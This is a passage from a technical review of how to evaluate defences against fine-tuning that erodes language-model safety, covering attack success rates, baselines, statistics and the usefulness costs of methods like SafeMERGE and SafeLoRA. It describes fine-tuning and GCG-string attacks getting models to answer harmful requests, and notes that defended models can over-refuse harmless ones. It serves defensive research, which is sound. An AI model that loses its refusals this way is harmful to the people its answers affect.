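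### Starting levels vary too much for a universal threshold

Lyu and colleagues tested three models on DirectHarm4 before any fine-tuning, using the same GPT-4 judge. Only the template changes within each row below.

| Starting model | Minimal template | Alpaca style | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.25% | 9.75% | 0.75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50.00% | 43.00% | 4.50% |

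No single ASR can count as safe for every model and prompt, because their starting levels differ. An ASR of 4.5% after fine-tuning would be far below the starting level for Mistral with the minimal template, equal to it for Mistral with the safety prompt, and clearly above it for Llama 2 with the safety prompt.

Llama 2's ASR range on DirectHarm4 widens further with two templates that omit the markers its developers put around a user's message. These templates gave 11.75% and 16.25%. On AdvBench, all five templates gave 0% or 0.19%, at most one prompt in 520.

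ASR can vary when the same model is measured again. Lyu and colleagues report an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 0.00% for the untuned Llama 2 with the safety prompt in their main results, and 0.75% in two later tables. The difference is only three prompts, but it makes ratios such as "twice the starting level" useless when the starting ASR is near zero.

Newer models also start at different levels of attack success. Zhang and colleagues measured three of them on three prompt sets, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

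| Starting model | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.75% | 3.50% | 5.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.00% | 9.50% | 7.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.50% | 6.50% | 10.69% |

Qwen2.5 has the lowest ASR of the three on DirectHarm4 and the highest on HEx-PHI, although differences this small could partly be chance. The gap between studies is much larger. In the work on input and output filters described earlier, Bayoumi and colleagues got 34.0% for the same Qwen model on HarmBench prompts, about five times the figure here. An evaluator who copies a starting level from another paper could easily be wrong by that much.

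Measured attack success depends on how harmful answers are counted. *SafeTune* (2026) reports tests of four small models with no system prompt, using 137 harmful prompts and three answers to each. The share of answers that were harmful was 2.9% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, 5.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, 29.2% for Gemma 3 1B and 46.7% for Qwen3.5 0.8B. The share of prompts that got at least one harmful answer was higher, at 54.0% for Gemma 3 and 74.5% for Qwen3.5. Either measure is legitimate, but a study must use the same one for the starting model and the defended model.

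In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two ASRs support a conclusion about relative safety if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. The paper covers jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning attacks, but the condition applies equally to both. If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p=1\%$ and $K=392$, a number of attempts taken from a published jailbreak study, that chance is 98%, compared with 1% for a single attempt.

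Invalid prompts can also inflate a starting level. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which Llama-2-7B-Chat reportedly had a starting attack success rate of 31%. Some of the prompts are hardly harmful, such as one asking how adult websites charge for subscriptions. When a well-defended chat model starts that high, the evaluator should read the prompts before attributing the rate to the model.

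### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues propose a defence, Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, that relies only on the choice of prompt templates. The developer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt, then adds one at deployment. Common practice is instead to keep the same template throughout, because a mismatch might hurt performance on the task.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs with each template, then evaluated each model with every template. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4 for the three chat templates, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

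| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with minimal | Tested with Alpaca style | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Minimal | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca style | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| With safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In every column, the ASR is highest when the training and test templates match. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave an ASR of 18.08%, worse than never using it (11.00%). Training with the minimal template and switching to the safety prompt for testing gave an ASR of 1.08%. That model scored 30.00% on GSM8K, compared with 33.51% when the safety prompt was used throughout.

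Using different prompts for training and testing is not enough to bring attack success back to the starting model's level. Training with the minimal template and testing with the Alpaca-style one gave an attack success rate of 20.50%, far above the starting model's 4.75%. Training with one safety prompt and testing with another also left refusals noticeably weaker. Lyu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens refusals most for inputs formatted like the training data, but say they don't yet understand why a safety prompt the model hasn't seen in training keeps its effect.

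The method also has limits that don't show up on DirectHarm4. When Llama 2 was attacked with GCG strings from JailbreakBench, the ASR with the safety prompt was 2% before fine-tuning and 15% after training with the minimal template. The ASR was nearly back at its starting level for direct requests but well above it for this attack.

### One result, two starting levels

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team also fine-tuned on GSM8K, shows how much depends on the choice of starting level.

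| Template in fine-tuning | Template in the test | ASR on DirectHarm4 | Harmful answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | minimal | 27.25% | 109 |
| No fine-tuning | safety prompt | 0.75% | 3 |
| Safety prompt | safety prompt | 27.00% | 108 |
| Minimal | minimal | 22.75% | 91 |
| Minimal | safety prompt | 4.50% | 18 |

The last row is Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Its ASR is one-sixth that of the untuned model without a safety prompt, but six times that of the untuned model with the safety prompt.

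The evaluator should test the starting model with the same template, system prompt, filters and decoding settings that the defended model will have in use. Users would meet the defended model with the safety prompt in place, so the right baseline for judging the defence is the starting model's attack success rate (ASR) with that prompt, which is 0.75%. Adding the prompt to the untuned model cut its ASR by 26.5 points, and an evaluator who left it out of the baseline would credit the defence with the prompt's effect.

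The 27.25% figure is still useful to a developer who runs the untuned model without a safety prompt and wants to know whether switching to the fine-tuned model would reduce harm. It would, but adding the prompt to the untuned model would reduce harm more.

### Safety recovered

With all three ASRs from the same conditions, an evaluator can calculate how much of the damage a defence prevents. Write $A_0$ for the starting model's ASR, $A_P$ for the ASR after plain fine-tuning and $A_D$ for the ASR with the defence. Then

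$$\text{safety recovered}=\frac{A_P-A_D}{A_P-A_0}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is

$$\frac{27.00-4.50}{27.00-0.75}=\frac{22.50}{26.25}\approx 86\%.$$

Lyu and colleagues don't report this measure, so I calculated the last two columns below from their attack success rates on DirectHarm4. Plain fine-tuning here means using the safety prompt throughout. The defended model was trained with the minimal template.

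| Model and data | Start | Plain | Defended | Safety recovered | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% | 94% | 1.08 points |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% | 92% | 1.75 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% | 86% | 3.75 points |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% | 67% | 14.50 points |

The defended Mistral model recovers two thirds of its lost safety but still answers four times as many harmful prompts as the untuned one. The percentage recovered also doesn't show how much damage fine-tuning did. DataShield also recovered 86% of the lost safety for Llama 3 on Alpaca, where plain fine-tuning had done little damage.

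When plain fine-tuning does little damage, the denominator approaches zero and safety recovered becomes unreliable. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a starting ASR of 27.25%, the formula gives −9,000%. The measure is worth reporting only alongside the three ASRs and the remaining rise, and only if the damage was clearly larger than chance variation.

### What a few hundred prompts can establish

Lyu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhang and colleagues give none for DataShield. The limits, intervals and sample sizes below are new calculations from standard formulas, with the prompts treated as a random sample of the requests that matter.

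An ASR of 0% does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

If no attacks succeed, the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 3.6% for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, 0.9% for the 400 in DirectHarm4 and 0.7% for the 520 in AdvBench. Counting only AdvBench's 58 distinct behaviours would raise its limit to 6.2%.

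A comparison of two models has to allow for uncertainty in both. For rates $p_D$ and $p_0$ on $n$ prompts each, the approximate 95% interval for the rise is

$$(p_D-p_0)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

The defended GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 18 harmful answers and the starting model gave 3, a rise of 3.75 points with an interval from about 1.55 to 5.95. (The approximation is rough when one count is as low as 3; a more careful method gives 1.6 to 6.3.) The interval excludes zero, so the rise is statistically significant, and Pure Tuning, Safe Testing did not fully return this model's attack success to the starting level.

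DataShield's results for Llama 3 are compatible with a rise of up to about 6 points on DirectHarm4, the same as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the measured rise is not significant. The filtered model gave 57 harmful answers and the starting model 51, a rise of 1.5 points with an interval from −3.2 to 6.2. The measurement is less precise than for GPT-3.5 Turbo because Llama 3 started with a higher rate of harmful answers.

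A result of "no significant difference" can't establish that two ASRs are comparable, because a test with too few prompts can miss even a large difference. An evaluator could therefore make almost any defence pass by using fewer prompts.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept, and then test whether the data rule out a loss that big. For a fine-tuning defence, the margin is a number of percentage points above the starting ASR. There are three possible outcomes:

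- If the whole interval is below the margin, the defence passes.
- If the whole interval is above the margin, the defence fails.
- If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided and the evaluator needs more prompts.

With a margin of 1 point, the defended GPT-3.5 Turbo fails. With a margin of 2 points, the result is undecided, because the interval for the increase in ASR starts at 1.55 points. The model would pass only with a margin of about 6 points, which would let its ASR rise from 0.75% to almost 7%.

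No formula gives the right margin, but it depends partly on how much harm the extra answers would do. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows about 20 more harmful answers. That may be tolerable for insults but not for malware, so the margin can be stricter for some categories.

The margin must also be much smaller than the rise in attack success from plain fine-tuning, or a model with no defence could pass. On AdvBench, for instance, the undefended Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K would have passed with almost any margin. A reasonable ceiling for the margin is a tenth of the rise from plain fine-tuning, which would be 2.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

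Evaluators should set the margin before seeing the defended model's results, and should check that the test has enough prompts. The table gives the number of prompts each model must answer for the defence to have an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, if the defence leaves the true ASR unchanged.

| Starting ASR | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 390 |
| 2% | about 770 |
| 10% | about 3,530 |
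| 50% | about 9,810 |

DirectHarm4 is just large enough for this test if the starting model's attack success rate is 1%. If the rate is 10%, close to the levels that Zhang and colleagues measured, the benchmark is far too small unless the evaluator pairs the results.

### Pairing the results by prompt

The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to refuse and others hard, so the models' failures tend to coincide. An evaluator who pairs the results can ignore the prompts on which both models did the same thing. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the defended model answered harmfully, and $c$ the number that only the starting model did. The rise is $(b-c)/n$, with an approximate standard error of

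$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, pairing the results by prompt would narrow the interval only a little. Even if the starting model's 3 failures were all among the defended model's 18, the interval would shrink from 1.55–5.95 to about 1.9–5.6 percentage points.

Pairing helps much more when the starting ASR is high. Suppose the starting model answers 200 of 400 prompts and the defended model answers 215. Without pairing, the interval for the change in ASR is −3.2 to 10.7 points. If the defended model answered 25 prompts that the starting model refused, and refused 10 that the starting model answered, the paired interval is 0.9 to 6.6 points, which excludes zero and so indicates a real rise.

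Pairing also shows which prompts account for the change, so someone can read them. Readers can't pair the results if a paper reports only two percentages, so authors should publish the verdict for every prompt.

### The same recipe can give different results

All of these intervals describe uncertainty about prompts and don't measure how much the results would change if someone reran the fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied that variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Some extra runs on Llama's own answers brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested these on 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and measured the share of requests that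 the model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs with different seeds. If the 73% run had included a useless defence, the unpaired formula would put the difference from the 82% run at between 3.5 and 14.5 points, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the defence worked. Most pairs of runs would differ less, but a researcher with only one run with the defence and one without can't tell how much of the difference is due to the seed.

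The other variations had smaller or less regular effects:

- Testing one checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7 gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one example, the same fine-tuned Llama first scolded the user for requesting abuse of Asian students, then wrote the abuse on another attempt.
- Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased Llama's average score. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. Mistral showed no clear effect.
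- Training Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions did much less damage than training on the human-written ones. With Dolly, one epoch of this even made the model slightly safer than at the start.

The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions without assistant training. This weakens the study as evidence about starting levels, because the original models may have had fewer refusals to lose than a safety-trained chat model. The point about seeds doesn't depend on this, though the size of the variation between seeds might.

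Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be worth more than single runs of five models, at least when a paper claims that one method is safer than another. Three runs are the bare minimum, because an interval from so few is very wide. For Llama 2 with the safety prompt throughout, Lyu and colleagues report an average ASR of 18.08% and a standard deviation of 2.49 points over three seeds, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way for the average over all possible seeds. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo figures come from a single run, so the interval of 1.55 to 5.95 understates the true uncertainty.

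Pooling three runs on 400 prompts as if they were 1,200 separate prompts would make the result look too precise. A better method is to resample both the prompts and the runs many times, calculate the rise in ASR each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs, this still tends to understate the uncertainty, so the paper should also report each run's ASR.

### When the ASR falls below the start

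Some defended models end up with a lower ASR than the starting model. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield rated safest cut ASR on DirectHarm4 from 9.50% to 0% for Qwen2.5 and from 11.00% to 0.75% for Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues describe such models as safer than the originals. Chance can't explain Qwen2.5's drop from 38 harmful answers to none, but over-refusal might, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models still answered harmless requests. Shorter replies might also explain it. In Dolly, the examples that DataShield rates safest tend to have short answers, and a model trained on such data may write replies too brief to contain anything harmful.

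*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had the lowest ASR of the safety methods compared in most settings but increased over-refusal in some models. It also reports that benign fine-tuning can reduce over-refusal. A defended model could therefore refuse more harmless requests than the same model after plain fine-tuning, but no more than the starting model, so the evaluator needs over-refusal rates for all three.

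Fine-tuning without a defence can also lower the attack success rate (ASR). After fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1's ASR fell from 7.93% to 5.17% on HEx-PHI but rose from 11.00% to 26.25% on DirectHarm4. An ASR below the starting model's on HEx-PHI is therefore not evidence that a defence preserved refusals on that benchmark.

A low average can also hide a new weakness. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied WildGuard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%, and a defence called FW-SSR lowered it to 3.6%. But on physical harm prompts, the ASR was 0% before and after plain fine-tuning and 10% with the defence. The paper attributes this to having too few examples of physical harm in the defence's safety data. The percentages are round, so the categories are probably small and the 10% may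 come from only a prompt or two. It would still be worth testing more physical harm prompts before relying on the average.

Harmful answers can also become more severe as they become less frequent. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety check on the finished model, and the team suspects there are further safeguards that outsiders can't see. Yet some of the remaining harmful answers were more toxic than any from the original, including a death threat. A lower ASR is good evidence of better safety only if the harmful answers are no more severe and the model still helps with harmless requests.

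### A decision procedure

1. Choose the prompts, judge, counting rule and non-inferiority margin before testing the defended model.
2. Test the starting model exactly as the defended model will run in use, including any safety prompt. If its ASR is surprisingly high, read the prompts and answers to find out why.
3. Run plain and defended fine-tuning with at least three seeds each, and preferably five.
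4. Check that plain fine-tuning raises the ASR by clearly more than the margin.
5. For each prompt set, calculate the rise from the starting model to the defended model, pairing by prompt and allowing for differences between runs.
6. If the whole 95% interval is below the margin, report that the ASR is back at the starting level to within that margin. If the whole interval is above it, report that it isn't. Otherwise call the result undecided and add prompts or runs.
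7. If the ASR is clearly below the start, test harmless requests and read the remaining harmful answers before calling the model safer.
8. Limit the conclusion to the prompt sets that passed, and publish the three ASRs, the remaining rise, the safety recovered and the results of every run.

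## Measuring what the defence costs in usefulness

A defence could bring a model's attack success rate (ASR) back to its starting level by undoing the fine-tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) report a very similar case in *SafeMERGE*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and then blended in weights from a safer copy of the model. One blending method gave an ASR of 4.3% on DirectHarm4, slightly below the starting model's 5.0%. But accuracy on PubMedQA dropped from 72.6% to 55.2%, exactly the score before fine-tuning. Judged by ASR alone, this was the best defence they tried for that model and task.

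A defended model may learn less of the fine-tuning task, lose some of its general ability, or start refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). Any of these effects can be large while the other two are close to zero, so an evaluator has to measure all three.

### What the usual tests can detect

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct final answers to school mathematics problems | Loss of other abilities, over-refusal |
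| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe answers to questions about medical research | Loss of the ability to explain or write, over-refusal |
| MMLU | Knowledge, through multiple-choice questions with four options | Poor writing, ignored instructions, over-refusal |
| IFEval | Whether answers obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit | Wrong content that obeys the instructions |
| XSTest, harmless part | Willingness to answer 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | Whether the answers are any good |
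| JailbreakBench, harmless part | Willingness to answer 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones | Whether the answers are any good |

If a model was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its GSM8K accuracy measures how well it learned the task. If it was fine-tuned on something else, the same score measures general ability. Many papers fine-tune on GSM8K and report GSM8K accuracy as "utility", which covers only the first of the three costs.

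A model can score well on the task it was fine-tuned for and still be seriously damaged elsewhere. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the science questions in ARC, its best accuracy on them rose from 78% to 87%. As described earlier, models trained this way often replied to unrelated prompts with a single letter. This fault does not lower ARC accuracy, because ARC questions are correctly answered with a single letter.

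### Task gain retained

Write $U_0$ for the starting model's score on the task, $U_P$ for the score after plain fine-tuning and $U_D$ for the score with the defence. Then

$$\text{task gain retained}=\frac{U_D-U_0}{U_P-U_0}.$$

A value of 0% means that the defended model scored the same on the task as the starting model, and 100% means that it improved as much as the model fine-tuned without a defence. The value can exceed 100%, and it is negative if the defended model ends up worse than the starting model. In one SafeMERGE experiment, a poor rule for choosing which layers to repair left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 42.1% on GSM8K, down from 73.8% before fine-tuning.

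The formula uses both comparison scores because either one alone can make a bad result look good. The same Llama model scored 73.80% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 78.24% after plain fine-tuning, and 74.20% with a defence called RESTA. With the defence, the model kept only 0.40 of the 4.44-point gain, or 9%, yet a paper that compared 74.20% only with 78.24% could fairly say that the defence preserved 95% of the accuracy.

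Leaving out the plainly fine-tuned model causes the opposite mistake. A related defence, RESTA-Instruct, took Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 54.6% to 65.7% on GSM8K, while plain fine-tuning took it to 77.0%. The defence lost about half of the gain from fine-tuning, but without the plain fine-tuning score, its 11-point improvement would look like a success.

Like safety recovered, this measure becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. Plain fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Llama 2's accuracy by only 4.7 points, from 22.67% to 27.37%. SafeMERGE retained 91% of that gain and SafeLoRA 74%, but their accuracies differ by only 0.81 points, or about 11 of the test's 1,319 questions. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. A task on which plain fine-tuning adds 15 or 20 points is a much better test of whether a defence interferes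 with learning.

Even a large gain may come partly from learning how to present an answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on Science10k, a set of science questions with reasoned answers, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 23.73% to 77.73%. The example question in their paper has four options, so the starting score is close to chance, which is implausibly low for this model. A defended model could therefore keep most of the gain by learning the format, even if it learned less science. Reading 50 of the starting model's wrong answers would show how many were wrong only in form.

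### SafeMERGE and four other defences

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA, on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, and compared five defences:

- SafeInstruct, which earlier sections called SafeInstr, mixes harmful requests with safe answers into the fine-tuning data.
- RESTA trains a separate copy of the model to be harmful, then subtracts part of that copy's changes from the fine-tuned model.
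- RESTA-Instruct blends the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the starting model. It comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*.
- SafeLoRA finds layers whose LoRA changes conflict with the original safety training, and projects those changes onto directions associated with that training.
- SafeMERGE finds the conflicting layers in the same way, but blends each one with the matching layer from a copy of the model trained to refuse.

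SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE both start from the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the earlier model without assistant training. From this difference they build a matrix $C_i$ for each layer $i$, which projects a change in weights onto the directions that assistant training used. With $\Delta W_i$ for the change made by fine-tuning, they calculate

$$\rho_i=\cos(\Delta W_i,\;C_i\,\Delta W_i).$$

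A low value means that the change points mostly in other directions. If $\rho_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, SafeMERGE replaces the change with

$$\alpha\,\Delta W_i+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_i^{\text{safe}},$$

where $\Delta W_i^{\text{safe}}$ comes from the copy trained to refuse. Raising $\tau$ repairs more layers, and lowering $\alpha$ repairs each of them more strongly. Both tend to reduce harmful answers and task accuracy together.

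These results are for Llama 2 on PubMedQA, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Model | PubMedQA accuracy | ASR on DirectHarm4 | Task gain retained | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 72.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| SafeInstruct | 71.2% | 12.2% | 92% | 4% |
| RESTA | 57.1% | 5.8% | 11% | 89% |
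| RESTA-Instruct | 64.5% | 8.1% | 53% | 59% |
| SafeLoRA | 71.4% | 10.7% | 93% | 24% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.2% | 8.1% | 98% | 59% |

RESTA comes closest to the starting ASR but loses nearly all the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE keeps almost all of that gain and gives about nine more harmful answers in 400. That 2.3-point gap in ASR is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, but the 15-point gap in accuracy is too large to be chance. RESTA-Instruct reaches the same ASR as SafeMERGE but loses far more task accuracy.

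SafeMERGE also did best overall. Across the eight combinations of model and task, it retained 91% to 124% of the task gain. In seven of the eight, its ASR on DirectHarm4 was the lowest or joint lowest among the defences. RESTA retained 8% to 48% of the gain, and RESTA-Instruct retained 50% to 93%.

The exact figures in the table are open to doubt. Djuhera and colleagues tried SafeInstruct with different numbers of safety examples, and the ASR for Llama 2 on PubMedQA was 12.5% with none, 26.0% with 100, 18.8% with 500, 15.2% with 1,000 and 12.2% with 2,500. Adding 100 safety examples is unlikely to have doubled the number of harmful answers. More likely, results vary a good deal between training runs, and the model fine-tuned without a defence in the table happened to be unusually safe. If so, every defence in the table recovered more safety than the last column suggests.

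Another concern is that the team chose the defences' settings on the same test sets they used for the results. They say this is standard practice because DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI have no separate validation prompts. SafeMERGE may have benefited more than the other defences, since it has a threshold, a blending weight and a choice of safety data to tune. To check this, the team repeated the search for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, choosing the threshold on a fifth of the data and testing on the rest. They found about the same best threshold and similar scores, which is reassuring, but the check covered only one of the eight combinations.

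RESTA's poor result also depends partly on how strongly the team applied it. They tried subtracting between 0.1 and 0.5 of the harmful copy's changes and chose 0.5. A smaller fraction would probably have preserved more task performance but less safety. The table reports each defence at only one setting, and a different setting might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

### When general ability barely moves

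None of the five defences lowered scores on MMLU or IFEval by much. The largest drops from the starting model, both with RESTA, were 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.4 on IFEval. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that all the defences preserve general reasoning.

The MMLU results for Llama 2 can't show whether the defences preserved its knowledge. The model scored 23.6% before fine-tuning and between 22.9% and 23.5% with the defences, while guessing among four options gives 25%. Because it was already at chance, a defence could have destroyed what it knew without changing the score. The other three models started at 63% or higher, so their results are evidence of how the defences affect knowledge.

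Even for those models, the fine-tuning was mild. It applied rank-8 LoRA to two weight matrices in each layer, and without any defence it lowered MMLU by at most 0.4 points and IFEval by at most 0.6. Full fine-tuning lowered MMLU far more in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. A defence may reduce usefulness more when it has to counter more damaging training.

Sometimes a defence restores ability lost in fine-tuning. Farn and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered its IFEval accuracy, especially after training on reasoning or medical conversations. Blending the fine-tuned model with the starting one recovered most of the loss.

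### SafeLoRA's safest and most accurate checkpoints

The same defence can seem to reduce usefulness a little or a lot, depending on which version of the model the evaluator reports. Vishnubhotla and colleagues searched over LoRA settings and epochs, producing 20 checkpoints for each model and task. SafeLoRA needs no further training, so they could apply it to finished checkpoints. They reported two defended versions, the one with the fewest harmful answers and the one with the highest task accuracy. For plain fine-tuning, they reported the most accurate checkpoint.

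Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers to their 1,840 prompts.

| Model and task | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | Safest SafeLoRA | Most accurate SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.94% / 5.11% | 68.46% / 6.93% | 49.73% / 2.50% | 67.78% / 3.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.07% / 5.11% | 74.07% / 3.62% | 67.73% / 3.29% | 69.93% / 6.72% |
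| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.70% / 27.01% | 72.78% / 8.46% | 78.09% / 6.59% | 79.08% / 6.94% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.43% / 6.80% | 76.80% / 7.03% | 70.96% / 5.11% | 81.58% / 5.86% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.73% / 6.80% | 77.73% / 5.71% | 67.80% / 6.57% | 75.93% / 9.74% |

In the first row, the safest checkpoint retained 17% of the task gain and the most accurate one retained 97%. The most accurate checkpoint got roughly 240 more of the 1,319 mathematics questions right, but gave about 12 more harmful answers out of 1,840, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. Both checkpoints gave fewer harmful answers than the starting model, so anyone aiming to return to the starting model's level of harmfulness had no reason to choose the safest one.

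Safety and utility figures must come from the same checkpoint. A paper that took its 2.50% harmful answers from one checkpoint and its 67.78% accuracy from another would report a combination that no single checkpoint achieved.

One workable rule is to discard every checkpoint whose ASR exceeds the starting model's by more than the non-inferiority margin, then pick the most accurate of those left. The evaluator should use validation prompts and questions to make this choice, and fresh ones for the final figures. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest of 20 harmfulness scores and reporting that same score makes the model look safer than it is, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance.

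### Qwen and the limits of the simple trade-off

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that, for Llama, SafeLoRA improved safety and consistently lowered capability. This broadly fits the GSM8K results, but on Science10k the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint for Llama 3.1 was less accurate than plain fine-tuning and gave almost twice as many harmful answers.

The Qwen results fit a simple trade-off between safety and accuracy even less well. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by six points over plain fine-tuning and slightly lowered its harmfulness. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint for Qwen3-8B also beat plain fine-tuning on both measures. On Science10k, SafeLoRA made Qwen3-8B less accurate and more harmful than plain fine-tuning did, at both checkpoints.

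SafeLoRA might raise accuracy because the weight difference it relies on reflects all of the model's assistant training, including training unrelated to safety. Projecting the fine-tuning update onto the directions of that difference could restore some of the ability to follow instructions or reason step by step that narrow fine-tuning had damaged. The study doesn't test this explanation, which would also have to account for the projection's failure on Science10k.

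Djuhera and colleagues likewise found that SafeLoRA raised accuracy on their Qwen models. Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 74.37% on GSM8K with SafeLoRA and 70.13% after plain fine-tuning. The gains in the other study are therefore less likely to have been luck. But an evaluator would have concluded that SafeLoRA caused no loss of usefulness after testing it only on Qwen and GSM8K, or that it was useless after testing it only on Qwen3-8B and Science10k. Two model families and two tasks are a sensible minimum for any general claim about lost usefulness.

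### Reporting the trade-off curve

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as SafeMERGE's threshold or the number of safety examples in SafeInstruct. Plotting task accuracy against ASR at each value of the setting gives a curve for each defence. The curves show how much accuracy each defence keeps at the same ASR, which a single row in a table can't show.

Farn and colleagues report their results this way, for three models and four tasks, with three training runs each. Their merged model has the weights

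$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The merged model is the starting model at $\lambda=0$ and the plainly fine-tuned one at $\lambda=1$. At intermediate values, it often had most of the task gain while its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench stayed near the starting level, and it sometimes did better on the task than the fine-tuned model. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, reduced the ASR only slightly.

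This kind of merging needs no extra data or training, so it is a good baseline for more elaborate methods. If a new defence retains 80% of the task gain at some ASR and plain merging retains 85% at the same ASR, the new defence isn't worth its complexity. The SafeMERGE paper reports RESTA-Instruct at only one blending weight, 0.5, so its results don't settle how merging compares with other defences at the same ASR.

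The curves were drawn with AdvBench, which is an easy test, and might look less favourable with DirectHarm4. For medical conversations and tool use, Farn and colleagues scored the task by how similar each answer was to a reference answer, so a medical reply could score well and still give the wrong dose.

When two defences' curves cross, neither is better in general. A provider who will accept almost no rise in ASR should compare them where ASR is low, while one with a second safety filter in front of the model might reasonably choose a point with higher ASR. A paper can support both decisions by publishing the accuracy and ASR of every checkpoint and marking the chosen one.

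### How far MMLU-Pro stands in for other tests

Hossain and colleagues use a single ability test, MMLU-Pro, in most of TamperBench because running half a dozen on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. To justify this, they ran a wider set of tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. In 28 of these, the attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. They then checked how often other scores had also fallen by at least 10%.

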